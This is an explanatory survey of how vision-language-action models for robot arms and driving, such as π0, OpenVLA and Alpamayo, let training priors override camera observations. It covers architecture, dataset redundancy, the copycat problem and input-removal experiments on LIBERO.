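# When strong priors override observations in embodied and robotic foundation models

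## How robot and driving models combine expectations with sensor input

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion, usually of a robot arm or a car. Developers generally start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots or driving. This training gives the VLA expectations about where objects are likely to be and what usually happens next. These expectations usually help, but sometimes they determine the motion even when the cameras show something else.

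In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instructed a simulated robot arm to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket, a task from the model's training, after removing the bottle from the scene. The arm still moved to where the bottle usually stands and closed its gripper on empty air. They present the episode as an illustration and do not name the model, so it does not show how often this happens.

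### The parts of a VLA

Most VLAs contain a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Recent VLMs mostly share one layout, which *OpenVLA* (2024) describes while introducing a VLA of the same name. A visual encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, usually called the backbone, then processes the patches and words as a single sequence. Each slot in the sequence is called a token.

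OpenVLA receives one image of the arm from an external camera and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". The image takes up 256 tokens, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Many other models also receive the machine's state, such as an arm's joint angles or a car's ego history (its recent speed and path). *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the instruction at dozens of tokens, compared with hundreds or thousands for the images, and identifies a risk that the text will have little influence. However, the network learns how much weight to put on each token, so the token counts alone don't determine how much influence the text has.

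The model combines its inputs through attention. At each layer of the network, every token collects a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with weights computed anew for each input. A mask determines which tokens can draw on which. A word in the instruction can affect the motion by more than one route. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the robot model π0.5, image tokens can draw on the instruction, and the motion generator then draws on those image tokens. This lets the word "butter" pick out the image patches that show the butter. Visual grounding means linking a word to the right object in the current image and using that link. But the motion generator can also draw on the instruction tokens directly, and this second route can select a destination regardless of where the butter is now.

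The motion generator comes in two main designs. In the first, used by OpenVLA, the backbone outputs motion commands as it would output words. Each command consists of seven numbers for moving the hand. The model divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins, and the backbone outputs one bin at a time. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, which is used in many robot tests, outputs continuous numbers instead. The second design adds a smaller network, the action expert, which produces a whole stretch of motion at once by flow matching.

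Flow matching turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps. In training, the program takes a demonstrated motion *a* and some random noise *ε* of the same shape, and blends them:

*z* = (1 − *t*)·*ε* + *t*·*a*, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The action expert receives the blend, together with information from the backbone, and learns to output the velocity *a* − *ε*, which is the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a new motion, it starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the velocity it predicts. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of size 0.1. If the noise sets one joint command to −0.4 and the right value is 0.6, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 cover the distance. The method suits robots because one situation often allows several good motions, and different noise can lead to different ones. A model that predicted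 the average might steer between two good paths and into the obstacle.

The starting noise contains no information about the scene or the instruction, which influence the motion only through the velocity predicted at each step. Several attempts to correct these models therefore adjust only that velocity.

These models learn by imitating human demonstrations. Each demonstration records what the cameras and joint sensors registered and what the human operator then did, and developers train the model to give high probability to the operator's action. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) states the objective as maximising the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *C*), where *o* is the recent observations and *C* is the instruction with any other context. This objective rewards a correct prediction regardless of which input produced it, which is much of the reason priors can override observations.

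### The models and the test tasks

The first of Physical Intelligence's π models, π0, combines a 3-billion-parameter VLM with a 300-million-parameter action expert and outputs 50 future actions at a time. Its developers trained it on about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, together with a public collection. Of its successors, outside researchers have examined π0.5 most closely. In π0.7, from April 2026, Ai and colleagues added a short history of past images and optional pictures of the goal. That model executes only the first 15 or 25 of its 50 planned actions before it plans again from new images, which gives it a chance to correct a bad plan. Physical Intelligence links public code for π0 and π0.5 but offers its latest models through a hosted service, which it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Independent tests have therefore concentrated on the older models.

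OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters and 970,000 demonstrations behind it, is fully open and for that reason a frequent test subject.

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of driving models. In the version described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a backbone named Cosmos-Reason receives images from several cameras and the ego history. It first writes a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and the driving decision, such as that the car should stop because the vehicle ahead has stopped. An action expert then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, ten per second, which a simple motion formula converts into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of this expert attends to the stored activations of the matching backbone layer. The expert can therefore use the images, ego history and reasoning trace when it generates the path, but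 the architecture does not determine which of them will influence the path most.

Alpamayo 1.5 is the subject of the most detailed diagnosis so far. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that it has the same architecture as R1, with additional reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of imitation) to make its reasoning and actions consistent. Outsiders can run Alpamayo 1 but cannot inspect its training data. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the weights but not the 80,000 hours of driving data. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents the newer Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is small enough to run inside the car and writes a reasoning trace only when needed. Its developers trained it partly by letting it drive in simulation and rewarding the outcome. The model still takes ego history as an input.

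Many of the robot tests run on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove or a named grocery item into a basket. Researchers commonly report results on four of its suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A developer trains a model on LIBERO's demonstrations and then counts its successes on the test tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that these are the same tasks the model was trained on. The instruction, objects and background stay the same, and only the starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice. Scores above 90% are common, but a model that had memorised one motion per task could score about as well, so researchers have to alter the scenes to find out what a model relies on.

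### When an expectation should win

A model's prior is what it expects or tends to do because of its training, before it takes account of current sensor input. The observation is that input, mainly camera images. Relying on a prior is often right. For example, a driver in fog assumes that the road continues as roads usually do, and a robot whose arm blocks its view of a cup is right to reach where cups normally stand.

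Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far evidence should shift a belief. Suppose an object is in its usual place 98% of the time, so the odds that it has moved are 2 to 98. If a camera image is 20 times as likely when the object has moved as when it has not, multiplying gives odds of 40 to 98, or a 29% chance that it has moved, so it is probably still in its usual place. If the image is 1,000 times as likely when the object has moved, the odds become 2,000 to 98 and the chance rises to 95%. In thick fog, the image is about equally likely either way, so the chance stays at about 2%.

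How a robot should act on a 29% chance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An arm that reaches for the wrong spot loses a few seconds, so it may as well try the usual place. But if hitting a stopped vehicle is a hundred times as bad as braking unnecessarily, a car should brake once the chance of a vehicle being there passes about 1%. A car may therefore need to change its plan on evidence that is too weak to justify changing an arm's.

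A strong prior is therefore no fault in itself. The fault is an action that stays the same when the evidence is decisive. There are at least two ways to arrive at it. A model may give the evidence too little weight, or it may start from a prior that is too extreme. With the object in its usual place 99.99% of the time, even the image that is 1,000 times likelier under "moved" lifts the chance only to about 9%. A model that never met the bottle anywhere else during training could well end up in that position. (No VLA is known to carry out this calculation, and its arm would go to the same place in either case.)

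### Four kinds of prior

A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer or action that the wording makes likely, whatever the image shows. For example, a model planning how to make coffee might write "take the mug from the cupboard" when the mug is in full view on the table, because text about making coffee often includes that step.

In a scene shortcut, a model performs the task that was paired with a familiar scene in training, even when the instruction asks for a different one. Zhang and colleagues left a LIBERO scene unchanged but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT still moved the arm to the location used in the scene's original task.

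In the same experiment, π0 did respond to the new request, but it moved the arm to where the newly named object had stood during training, although the object was now elsewhere. This is the instruction shortcut, in which the model uses the words to select a remembered location and fails to correct it from the image. When Zhang and colleagues moved the butter, π0.5 likewise returned to its old location.

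Driving models also have an ego-history shortcut, which does not involve language. The model predicts the car's next motion from its recent speed and path and makes little use of the road scene. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in the lane ahead of a simulated car controlled by Alpamayo-1.5. The model's planned travel distance tracked the car's past speed far more closely than the distance to the obstacle. KE:SAI list the closely related "copycat problem" as one of the two main difficulties in training driving models.

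The scene shortcut fits the definition of a prior a little awkwardly, because it does use the camera image. Fang and colleagues, who prefer the name "vision shortcut", offer a formula that helps:

P(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ P(*a* | *o*) · P(*l* | *a*, *o*)

Here *a* is the action, *o* the observation and *l* the instruction. The first factor on the right describes what the arm tends to do in a scene like this one regardless of the instruction, and the second describes how well the instruction fits that action. If demonstrations in a given scene almost always showed one task, the first factor concentrates on that task and an ordinary instruction cannot outweigh it. The model therefore uses the image to recognise the scene and ignores the instruction, whereas with the instruction and ego-history shortcuts it ignores what the image currently shows.

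An episode often has more than one possible explanation. When the robot grasped at empty air where the salad dressing usually sits, it could have been repeating the motion it learned for that scene or going to the location it learned for the words "salad dressing". Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction with strings of nonsense letters and got nearly the same motion, which favours the first explanation.

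### Overriding and other ways to fail

When a robot arm moves to the wrong place or a car does not brake, a prior may not be the cause. Random error is the easiest alternative to rule out, because random errors scatter. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials with a new instruction in a familiar scene. The grasps clustered around the object in the instruction and the object from the training task. With no instruction, they centred mainly on the training object.

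Lack of skill is harder to rule out. In unaltered scenes, π0.5 reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes, even after Zhang and colleagues had blocked the direct route from instruction to motion, so the arm can clearly reach for these objects. This doesn't show that it can reach them equally well at positions it never practised. The best evidence that it can is that π0.5 reaches moved objects in a minority of episodes. For a car, the corresponding question is whether the motion generator can produce firm braking at all.

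For the remaining category, failures of perception, Cercola and colleagues supply two useful concepts. The first is availability: a fact about the scene is available if it can be read from the model's internal representation. To test this, researchers record the network's activations on scenes with and without an obstacle, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart using only those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new scenes, the activations contain the information. This doesn't show that the model is aware of the obstacle or uses the information, because the classifier may pick up a trace that has no effect on anything the model does.

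Action authority is how much an action changes when one fact changes and everything else stays fixed. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second plans to cover 64 metres in the next 6.4 seconds. The model then plans again with a stopped lorry 20 metres ahead and the same street, light and ego history. The lorry has authority over the plan if the planned distance drops below 20 metres, but almost none if it drops only to 60. Cercola and colleagues define authority as the difference between the model's trajectory distributions with and without the hazard, but they mostly measure it by planned distance and by how often the planned path hits the obstacle. Authority is a matter of degree, so deciding when it is insufficient takes judgement. They call it insufficient when the plan changes little compared with its response to an input already known to matter, and still ends in contact.

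In the strict sense, a prior overrides an observation when the model has registered the observation and can act on it, but the observation has too little influence on what the model does. Other failures have different remedies. A better camera may help a model that has not registered the lorry, and demonstrations of hard braking may help one that cannot brake. Neither will necessarily help a model that registers the lorry and can brake but keeps to its past speed. It is unclear which failure occurred in the salad dressing episode. The arm had the skill and its error was clearly not random, but nobody looked inside the model to see whether it had registered the missing bottle.

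## Where the strong priors come from

Imitation training rewards any correct prediction, so a model can learn to rely on anything that accompanies the right action in the demonstrations, even if it played no part in the operator's decision. Researchers have proposed four causes for the resulting priors: habits the VLM had before any robot training, demonstrations that are too uniform, the smoothness of motion over time, and damage that robot training does to visual grounding. All four could affect the same model.

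### Priors inherited from the VLM

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts how Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that early models trained on a standard set of questions about pictures often answered correctly from the question text alone. Today's vision-language models build on language models trained mostly on text, and many still tend to rely more on the words than on the picture.

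In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs a question, an image and a short text about the image that was sometimes wrong. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. When a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, they checked which answer it gave with both. With wrong text about everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text's answer 86% of the time (excluding answers that matched neither), and its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. Claude Sonnet gave the text's answer 10% of the time and lost no accuracy.

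Deng and colleagues suspect that the text bias comes from an imbalance in the training data. For a model trained on *N* text-only examples and *M* examples with images, their upper bound on the error in image tasks contains the term *c*·*N*/(*N* + *M*), where *c* is an error that arises between the two kinds of data. The bound for text tasks contains *c*·*M*/(*N* + *M*). With nine text examples for every image example, the term is 0.9*c* for image tasks and 0.1*c* for text tasks. But an upper bound only limits how large the error can get, so the theorem is consistent with a text bias but doesn't prove that one must occur. The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 29% to 71% when the text was wrong.

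In those tests, the misleading text was part of the input. A robot's instructions seldom describe the scene wrongly, so expectations stored in the model matter more for robots. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked five leading VLMs of the time to count features in edited pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models made no mistakes on the unedited pictures but were right only 17% of the time on the edited ones, where 76% of their answers matched the usual count. Masking out the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar look of the whole picture seems to help trigger the stored answer.

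Somewhat newer models do better but still fail often. In Sun, Tu and colleagues' *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 78% of questions correctly on ordinary images and 47% on images altered to break a familiar rule. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 71% to 47%. Nearly all the errors on altered images matched what the familiar rule predicts. The prompts reminded the models of that rule before asking the question, which pushed them toward the wrong answer, so the results probably overstate the problem in normal use. The news site The Decoder reports a test in which researchers asked later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. Every model described visual details in over 60% of cases. Models can therefore produce such details from wording alone, though this test had no real image to contradict them.

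A wrong count doesn't show whether the model missed the extra leg or registered it and answered from memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, separated the two by putting worked examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". If a model cannot count legs, a few examples should not help much. With 16 examples, the largest model they tested (235 billion parameters) gained 27 points on altered images and only 3 on ordinary ones, so it could often count the legs but its prior had outweighed that ability. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, about the size of the backbones in π0 and OpenVLA, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on altered images.

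*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) likewise reports that the visual information is present inside VLMs even when the answer follows the language prior. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, reach the same view by questioning small VLMs, but their evidence is weaker. One of their pictures shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, and a model might wrongly complete a caption about the women with "volleyball". In such cases the models usually agreed that soccer was being played (64% to 93% of the time, depending on the model), but correctly denied that the women were playing volleyball only 16% to 30% of the time. However, the right answer was always "yes" to the first type of question and "no" to the second, so a tendency to say "yes" would produce much the same pattern.

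Strong priors don't always override the image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five small VLMs on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the colour in the picture, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is, they often answered "blue", and accuracy dropped to between 18% and 56%, because the image overrode the prior when it should not have. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, also found that VLMs mostly follow the image on colour. Naming the object in the question ("banana" instead of "object") made six VLMs slightly less likely to report its altered colour. In five of them, this effect, measured against the answer without the name, grew as the researchers removed colour from the photograph. The direction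 of that change is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a prior should count for more when the evidence is weaker. Colour may be easier to read from an image than the number of legs, which would explain much of the difference between these results and those of Vo and colleagues.

Inherited priors can explain why a model that plans in words would send a robot to the cupboard for a mug that is on the table, but not why the arm reached for the missing salad dressing. Nothing on the internet would teach a VLM that the bottle stands at one particular spot on a simulated LIBERO table, so the model must have learned that from the demonstrations.

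### Redundant demonstrations

Recording robot demonstrations is slow, and operators often repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the scene shortcut to this practice. Bayes' rule splits the policy into three factors:

p(*a* | *o*, *l*) = p(*a* | *o*) · p(*l* | *a*, *o*) / p(*l* | *o*)

This is the earlier formula for the scene shortcut with its denominator restored, where *a* is the action, *o* the observation and *l* the instruction. Suppose that every demonstration in front of a certain cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". The image alone then settles what the instruction is, so p(*l* | *o*) = 1. Knowing the action as well cannot add to a certainty, so p(*l* | *a*, *o*) = 1 too. The two factors cancel and leave

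p(*a* | *o*, *l*) = p(*a* | *o*).

On these demonstrations, a policy that ignores the instruction does exactly as well as one that follows it.

The cancellation is only approximate if a scene sometimes comes with another task. Lian and colleagues give a limit that covers this case:

I(*l*; *a* | *o*) ≤ H(*l* | *o*)

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the image is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If one scene supports ten equally common tasks, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, the right side is about 3.3 bits. If one task makes up 98% of a scene's demonstrations and another the remaining 2%, it is 0.14 bits, so a policy gains little by learning to use the instruction. Consistent with this, Lian and colleagues found that a policy trained without instructions failed on Goal but did nearly as well as a normal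 one on most of LIBERO.

The derivation shows that a policy *can* ignore the instruction and still fit the training data equally well, not that it will. It also does not establish how the policy will respond to a new request. As Fang and colleagues point out in *When Vision Overrides Language*, a scene usually allows many tasks, and the demonstrations cover only a few. For a task outside that set, p(*l* | *o*) is zero in the training data and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The demonstrations therefore do not determine the right action, and what the robot does depends on which of several policies that fit them equally well was found in training.

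The instruction shortcut follows from the same argument with the roles reversed. Let *x* be the position of the object that the instruction names:

p(*a* | *x*, *l*) = p(*a* | *l*) · p(*x* | *a*, *l*) / p(*x* | *l*)

If the butter is always in the same place, then the word "butter" already gives its position. The last two factors are both 1, and the policy doesn't need to check where the butter is. It still needs the cameras to guide the hand, so it may look responsive to vision. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy as using the instruction to select a familiar motion, then visual feedback to adjust it.

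They also show that flow matching does not prevent a model from learning to ignore the scene. The velocity that minimises the training error is the average of *a* − *ε*, the demonstrated action minus the noise, over the demonstrations that fit the current blend of the two, the image and the instruction. If the instruction nearly determines the demonstrated motion, leaving out the rest of the scene hardly changes that average.

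Learning to look for an object can improve a policy's training accuracy very little. Suppose the object is in its usual place in 98 of 100 demonstrations. A policy that always reaches there is right 98% of the time, and one that finds the object in the image is right 100% of the time, so looking gains 2 percentage points. If the table is then rearranged so that the object is in its usual place only one time in ten, the policy that looks still succeeds, while the other falls to 10%. The two unusual demonstrations do push the model towards looking, but not often. If training uses random batches of 32 examples, just over half the batches contain no unusual case (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). The model may also learn those two demonstrations as exceptions, perhaps by some other detail of the scene, without learning to look for the object.

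Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind would not change these proportions. Chen and colleagues varied the training data from a quarter to all of LIBERO's demonstrations, and success on tasks that required a new action stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

In much of LIBERO, the scene and the instruction each identify the task, so a policy can fit the demonstrations equally well by using the scene shortcut, using the instruction shortcut, or locating the object. This helps explain how OpenVLA-OFT and π0 could train on the same tasks and learn different shortcuts.

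Xie and Alanwar tested this account by keeping the scene fixed and giving OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for another task that was possible there. On the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task, the policy carried out the new instruction in 97% of episodes. On the Object suite, where the layout also identifies the task, it did so in 0% to 1%. The π0.5 model matched it on Goal, but on Object it carried out the new instruction in 28% of episodes, the scene's original task in 30% and neither in 42%. Redundancy therefore matters a great deal, but models trained on the same redundant data can neglect the instruction to different degrees.

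Xie and Alanwar then tried to create a shortcut deliberately. They painted a coloured square into the corner of every training image for Goal, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task perfectly, so by the redundancy argument the policy could have stopped using the instruction. But when the two disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the model already being able to use the instruction before this training began. Once the instruction had fitted the data, the square could not improve the fit. Redundancy therefore makes a shortcut possible, but the model seems to use whichever input had a head start. However, this was a single manipulation, and on Object they say the layout had the head start, so the idea explains these results better than it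 would have predicted them.

### Correlation over time

The ego-history shortcut also comes from redundancy, but this redundancy has a partly physical cause. A car cannot change speed instantly, so its recent speed helps predict its next speed whatever scenes developers record.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified the general problem. The imitator observes everything the expert observed but does not know which of those things caused the expert's actions, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. In a robot example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot may work out the cup's position from the bowl. It will then grasp the cup successfully until someone moves one of them.

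The problem is worse when the misleading input is an effect of the action. For example, suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that receives images of the dashboard could predict braking very accurately from the light. If it then drove on its own, it might never brake, because the light stays off until the car is already braking.

A model that receives a history of observations can learn to repeat its previous action instead of responding to the current scene. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. Copying works because motion is smooth. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, and its speed is recorded ten times a second, the speed changes by only 0.3 metres per second between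 records, so repeating the last value is still nearly right.

Over a longer horizon, a prediction that copies the car's current motion can be badly wrong in some cases and still have a low average error. Alpamayo predicts 6.4 seconds ahead. In that time, a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres if it holds its speed, but stops after about 17 metres if it brakes. If one recording in 100 contains such a stop, the 47-metre error adds less than half a metre to the average error.

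The recordings also contain few examples of the decision to start braking. Once the human driver has begun to brake, the ego history includes the falling speed, and a model can predict the rest of the stop from that. A stop from 10 metres per second takes about three seconds, or some 30 records, and the road scene is essential only for the first few.

The correlation no longer holds when the model drives. In the recordings, past speed contained information about the road because a human had looked at the road and responded, whereas the model's past speed reflects its own earlier outputs. If the model fails to slow down for a stopped lorry, its ego history a moment later shows a car travelling steadily. In the recordings, a steady past usually meant a steady future, so each failure to brake makes another more likely.

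More recordings of ordinary driving would not help much, since they contain the same correlation. Withholding the ego history would remove useful information, because the car's next position depends on its current speed.

### Loss of visual grounding during robot training

Robot training changes the VLM's weights, and the imitation objective doesn't protect abilities that the demonstrations don't require. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the mismatch between the internet data that a VLM is first trained on and the much narrower robot data that follows. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) presents a strong version of the hypothesis, that VLAs largely lose their original vision-language capabilities. On this view, an arm might ignore the butter's new position because the model can no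 longer connect the word "butter" to the right part of the image.

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. They gave OpenVLA an easily grasped carrot and several boards with pictures on them, and told it to put the carrot on a particular board, such as the one showing a yield sign. They then showed the same scenes to the VLM that OpenVLA was built from and asked whether it saw the named board and where. OpenVLA did much worse than the VLM in nearly every category, particularly traffic signs, arrows, weather icons and public information signs. Only its performance on colour was preserved, perhaps because robot demonstrations often mention colours. OpenVLA's internal representations of the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" had also become harder to tell apart.

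The VLM had to answer a question, whereas OpenVLA had to act, so OpenVLA might have recognised the yield sign but not used it to choose a destination. The carrot test therefore measures action authority and cannot by itself show a loss of availability. The blurred representations do suggest a real loss, but that evidence covers only three kinds of object in one model.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training the VLM Qwen3-VL on robot data alone reduced its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in an image, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-and-answer data did not prevent the decline. But POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero therefore probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it is weak evidence that the model could no longer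 detect the objects.

The hypothesis also has a counterexample in π0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured attention before and after robot training and found that grounding weakened in π0 but survived in π0.5. Yet π0.5 still usually reached for the object's old position, so a model can keep its grounding and still have the instruction shortcut.

Erosion also does not explain where the arm will go instead. If a model cannot find the butter, its arm could end up anywhere on the table. The redundant demonstrations supply the old position as a default, so erosion may cause harm by removing the only thing that could have corrected that default.

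### What each account predicts

| Account | Errors to expect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Priors inherited from the VLM | Plans and actions fit what is usual in the world at large, and the VLM makes similar errors before robot training | The original VLM describes the scene correctly, but the VLA built on it acts wrongly |
| Redundant demonstrations | The arm repeats the scene's training task or goes to the named object's training position | The errors persist after training in which scenes, instructions and positions vary independently |
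| Correlation over time | Planned speed follows the ego history, with the worst errors when braking should begin | The plan barely changes when the ego history changes and the road scene stays the same |
| Loss of visual grounding | The VLA fails to locate objects that the original VLM could locate | The VLA's internal activations locate the moved object, but the arm goes to the old position |

If redundancy explains these priors, success should stay high when the instruction is reworded or the tablecloth is changed, because the familiar motion is still correct. Swapping two objects makes that motion wrong, so the model should fail by smoothly performing a motion it has practised. Removing the instruction should help to tell the two shortcuts apart, because a policy with the scene shortcut should hardly be affected, whereas one with the instruction shortcut would have no basis for choosing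 a destination.

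## Tests that take an input away

A direct way to find out whether a model uses an input is to withhold it. If a robot does as well without instructions as with them, the tasks did not require the instructions, and the robot may not have been using them. Researchers either train a second model that never receives the input, or blank the input of a finished model while it runs. If the second model does well, the remaining inputs are enough for the benchmark, but this reveals little about the first model, which may still use the withheld input. Blanking the input tests the finished model directly, but may put it in a situation that its training did not include.

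The method predates VLAs. In vision-and-language navigation, a simulated agent follows written directions through a building. By 2019, researchers in that field were training agents on only the directions or only the images to see how much of the full score an agent could get from one input.

### Robots without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with a 4-billion-parameter backbone without showing it any instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from the simulator RoboCasa, it succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. They say the gap is small because the training and test scenes were similar, so the model could infer the task from what was on the table. But both models failed more than half the time, and some of those failures were presumably bad grasps that no instruction could have prevented. Such failures would make the gap look smaller.

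They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, where success rates are much higher. Fang and colleagues ran the complementary test in *When Vision Overrides Language*, running trained models without instructions. The table gives the success rates without instructions, with the rates with instructions in brackets.

| Model | Instruction missing during | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
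| Lian and colleagues' model | Training and testing | 90.2% (97.8%) | 99.6% (98.8%) | 9.8% (97.4%) | 86.0% (92.0%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Testing only | 83.2% (97.6%) | 98.2% (98.4%) | 10.0% (97.9%) | 85.0% (94.5%) |
| π0.5 | Testing only | 68.2% (98.8%) | 56.6% (98.2%) | 10.2% (98.0%) | 71.6% (92.4%) |
| π0 | Testing only | 28.0% (96.8%) | 26.8% (98.8%) | 3.4% (95.8%) | 15.6% (85.2%) |

Goal has ten tasks, so a model that always performed the same one would score 10%. Three of the four models score almost exactly 10%.

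The Object suite shows why the two kinds of removal should be interpreted separately. A model can score 99.6% on the suite without ever having received an instruction, so the suite doesn't require instructions. OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing when its instructions are removed, as expected of a model with the scene shortcut. But π0 loses 72 percentage points, so it depends on an input that the suite doesn't require, which fits the instruction shortcut it showed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A large drop therefore doesn't show that a model uses the instruction as intended, to find the named object in the image.

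An empty instruction may also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. On Goal, π0 scored 3.4%, worse than it would have scored by repeating one task competently. Some of its losses on the other suites could have the same cause.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also reports that blank instructions left OpenVLA-OFT's performance on Object largely unchanged. But it found a significant drop only on Long, whereas Fang and colleagues found by far the largest drop on Goal. Their result is easier to believe, because a model without instructions has no information about which of Goal's ten tasks to perform.

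In less familiar scenes, instructions can matter much more. Lian and colleagues trained another model without instructions on two large collections of real-robot demonstrations, then tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from the training images. It succeeded in almost no episodes, while a similar model with instructions succeeded in 55.2%. This gap was hard to foresee from the training error, which was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. The model trained without instructions had presumably learned to recognise tasks from details of the training scenes that were missing in the simulator.

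### Robots without a reliable image

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. They trained a small VLA on short movements in one direction, such as lowering an object towards a target. They tested it on 100 cases in each of four conditions, with the robot's joint state kept the same.

| Image supplied | Movements in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstrated direction |
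|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| An unpaired image of the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

The first measure counts a movement as correct if it ends anywhere on the instructed side, so random movements would score 50%. The second is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and demonstrated movements, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When the image came from the opposite movement, the arm went against the instruction more often than it followed it.

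This is a scene shortcut, because the image influenced the direction more than the words did. The substituted images were ordinary camera images, so the unfamiliarity of a blank image can't explain the result. However, they could conflict with the joint state, and that combination would also be unfamiliar. The training data may also have made the instruction unnecessary, because an arm about to move down often starts from a high position visible in the image. Lin and colleagues tested one model with about a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models trained on more varied data. They also use the result to argue for their own training method.

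In real use, a camera can go dark or keep sending the same image. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates both faults for π0.5 and for GR00T, a robot VLA from NVIDIA. Each model received images from a scene camera and a wrist camera, along with the arm's joint state. Across 450 LIBERO episodes per condition, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% with the scene camera black and 13.1% with the wrist camera black. GR00T succeeded in 51.6% and 12.2% in the same two conditions. Frozen images reduced success further, to between 5.8% and 9.3% for the scene camera and at most 3.6% for the wrist camera.

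So both models clearly use their cameras, and they keep acting on an outdated image. For the first 20 steps after the wrist image froze, their commands were nearly identical to the normal ones. By steps 50 to 79, the direction of their commands was almost unrelated to the normal direction. The failures were also rougher than those with a black image. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0.5 displaced other objects in 42.7% of episodes when the wrist camera was frozen from the start, compared with 5.3% when it was black.

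When the image is frozen, the arm relies too much on what the camera supplies, which is nearly the reverse of a prior overriding an observation. Yet π0.5 is also the model that usually reached for the butter's old position, so a model that does much worse without a camera may still choose its destination from memory.

Suh and colleagues also hid only the objects in the image. In versions of the models without joint-state input, hiding the objects from the wrist camera cut success from about 95% to at most 2.7%, even though the scene camera still showed them. Hiding them from the scene camera left success between 36.0% and 57.3%. The models had evidently not learned to use one view in place of the other.

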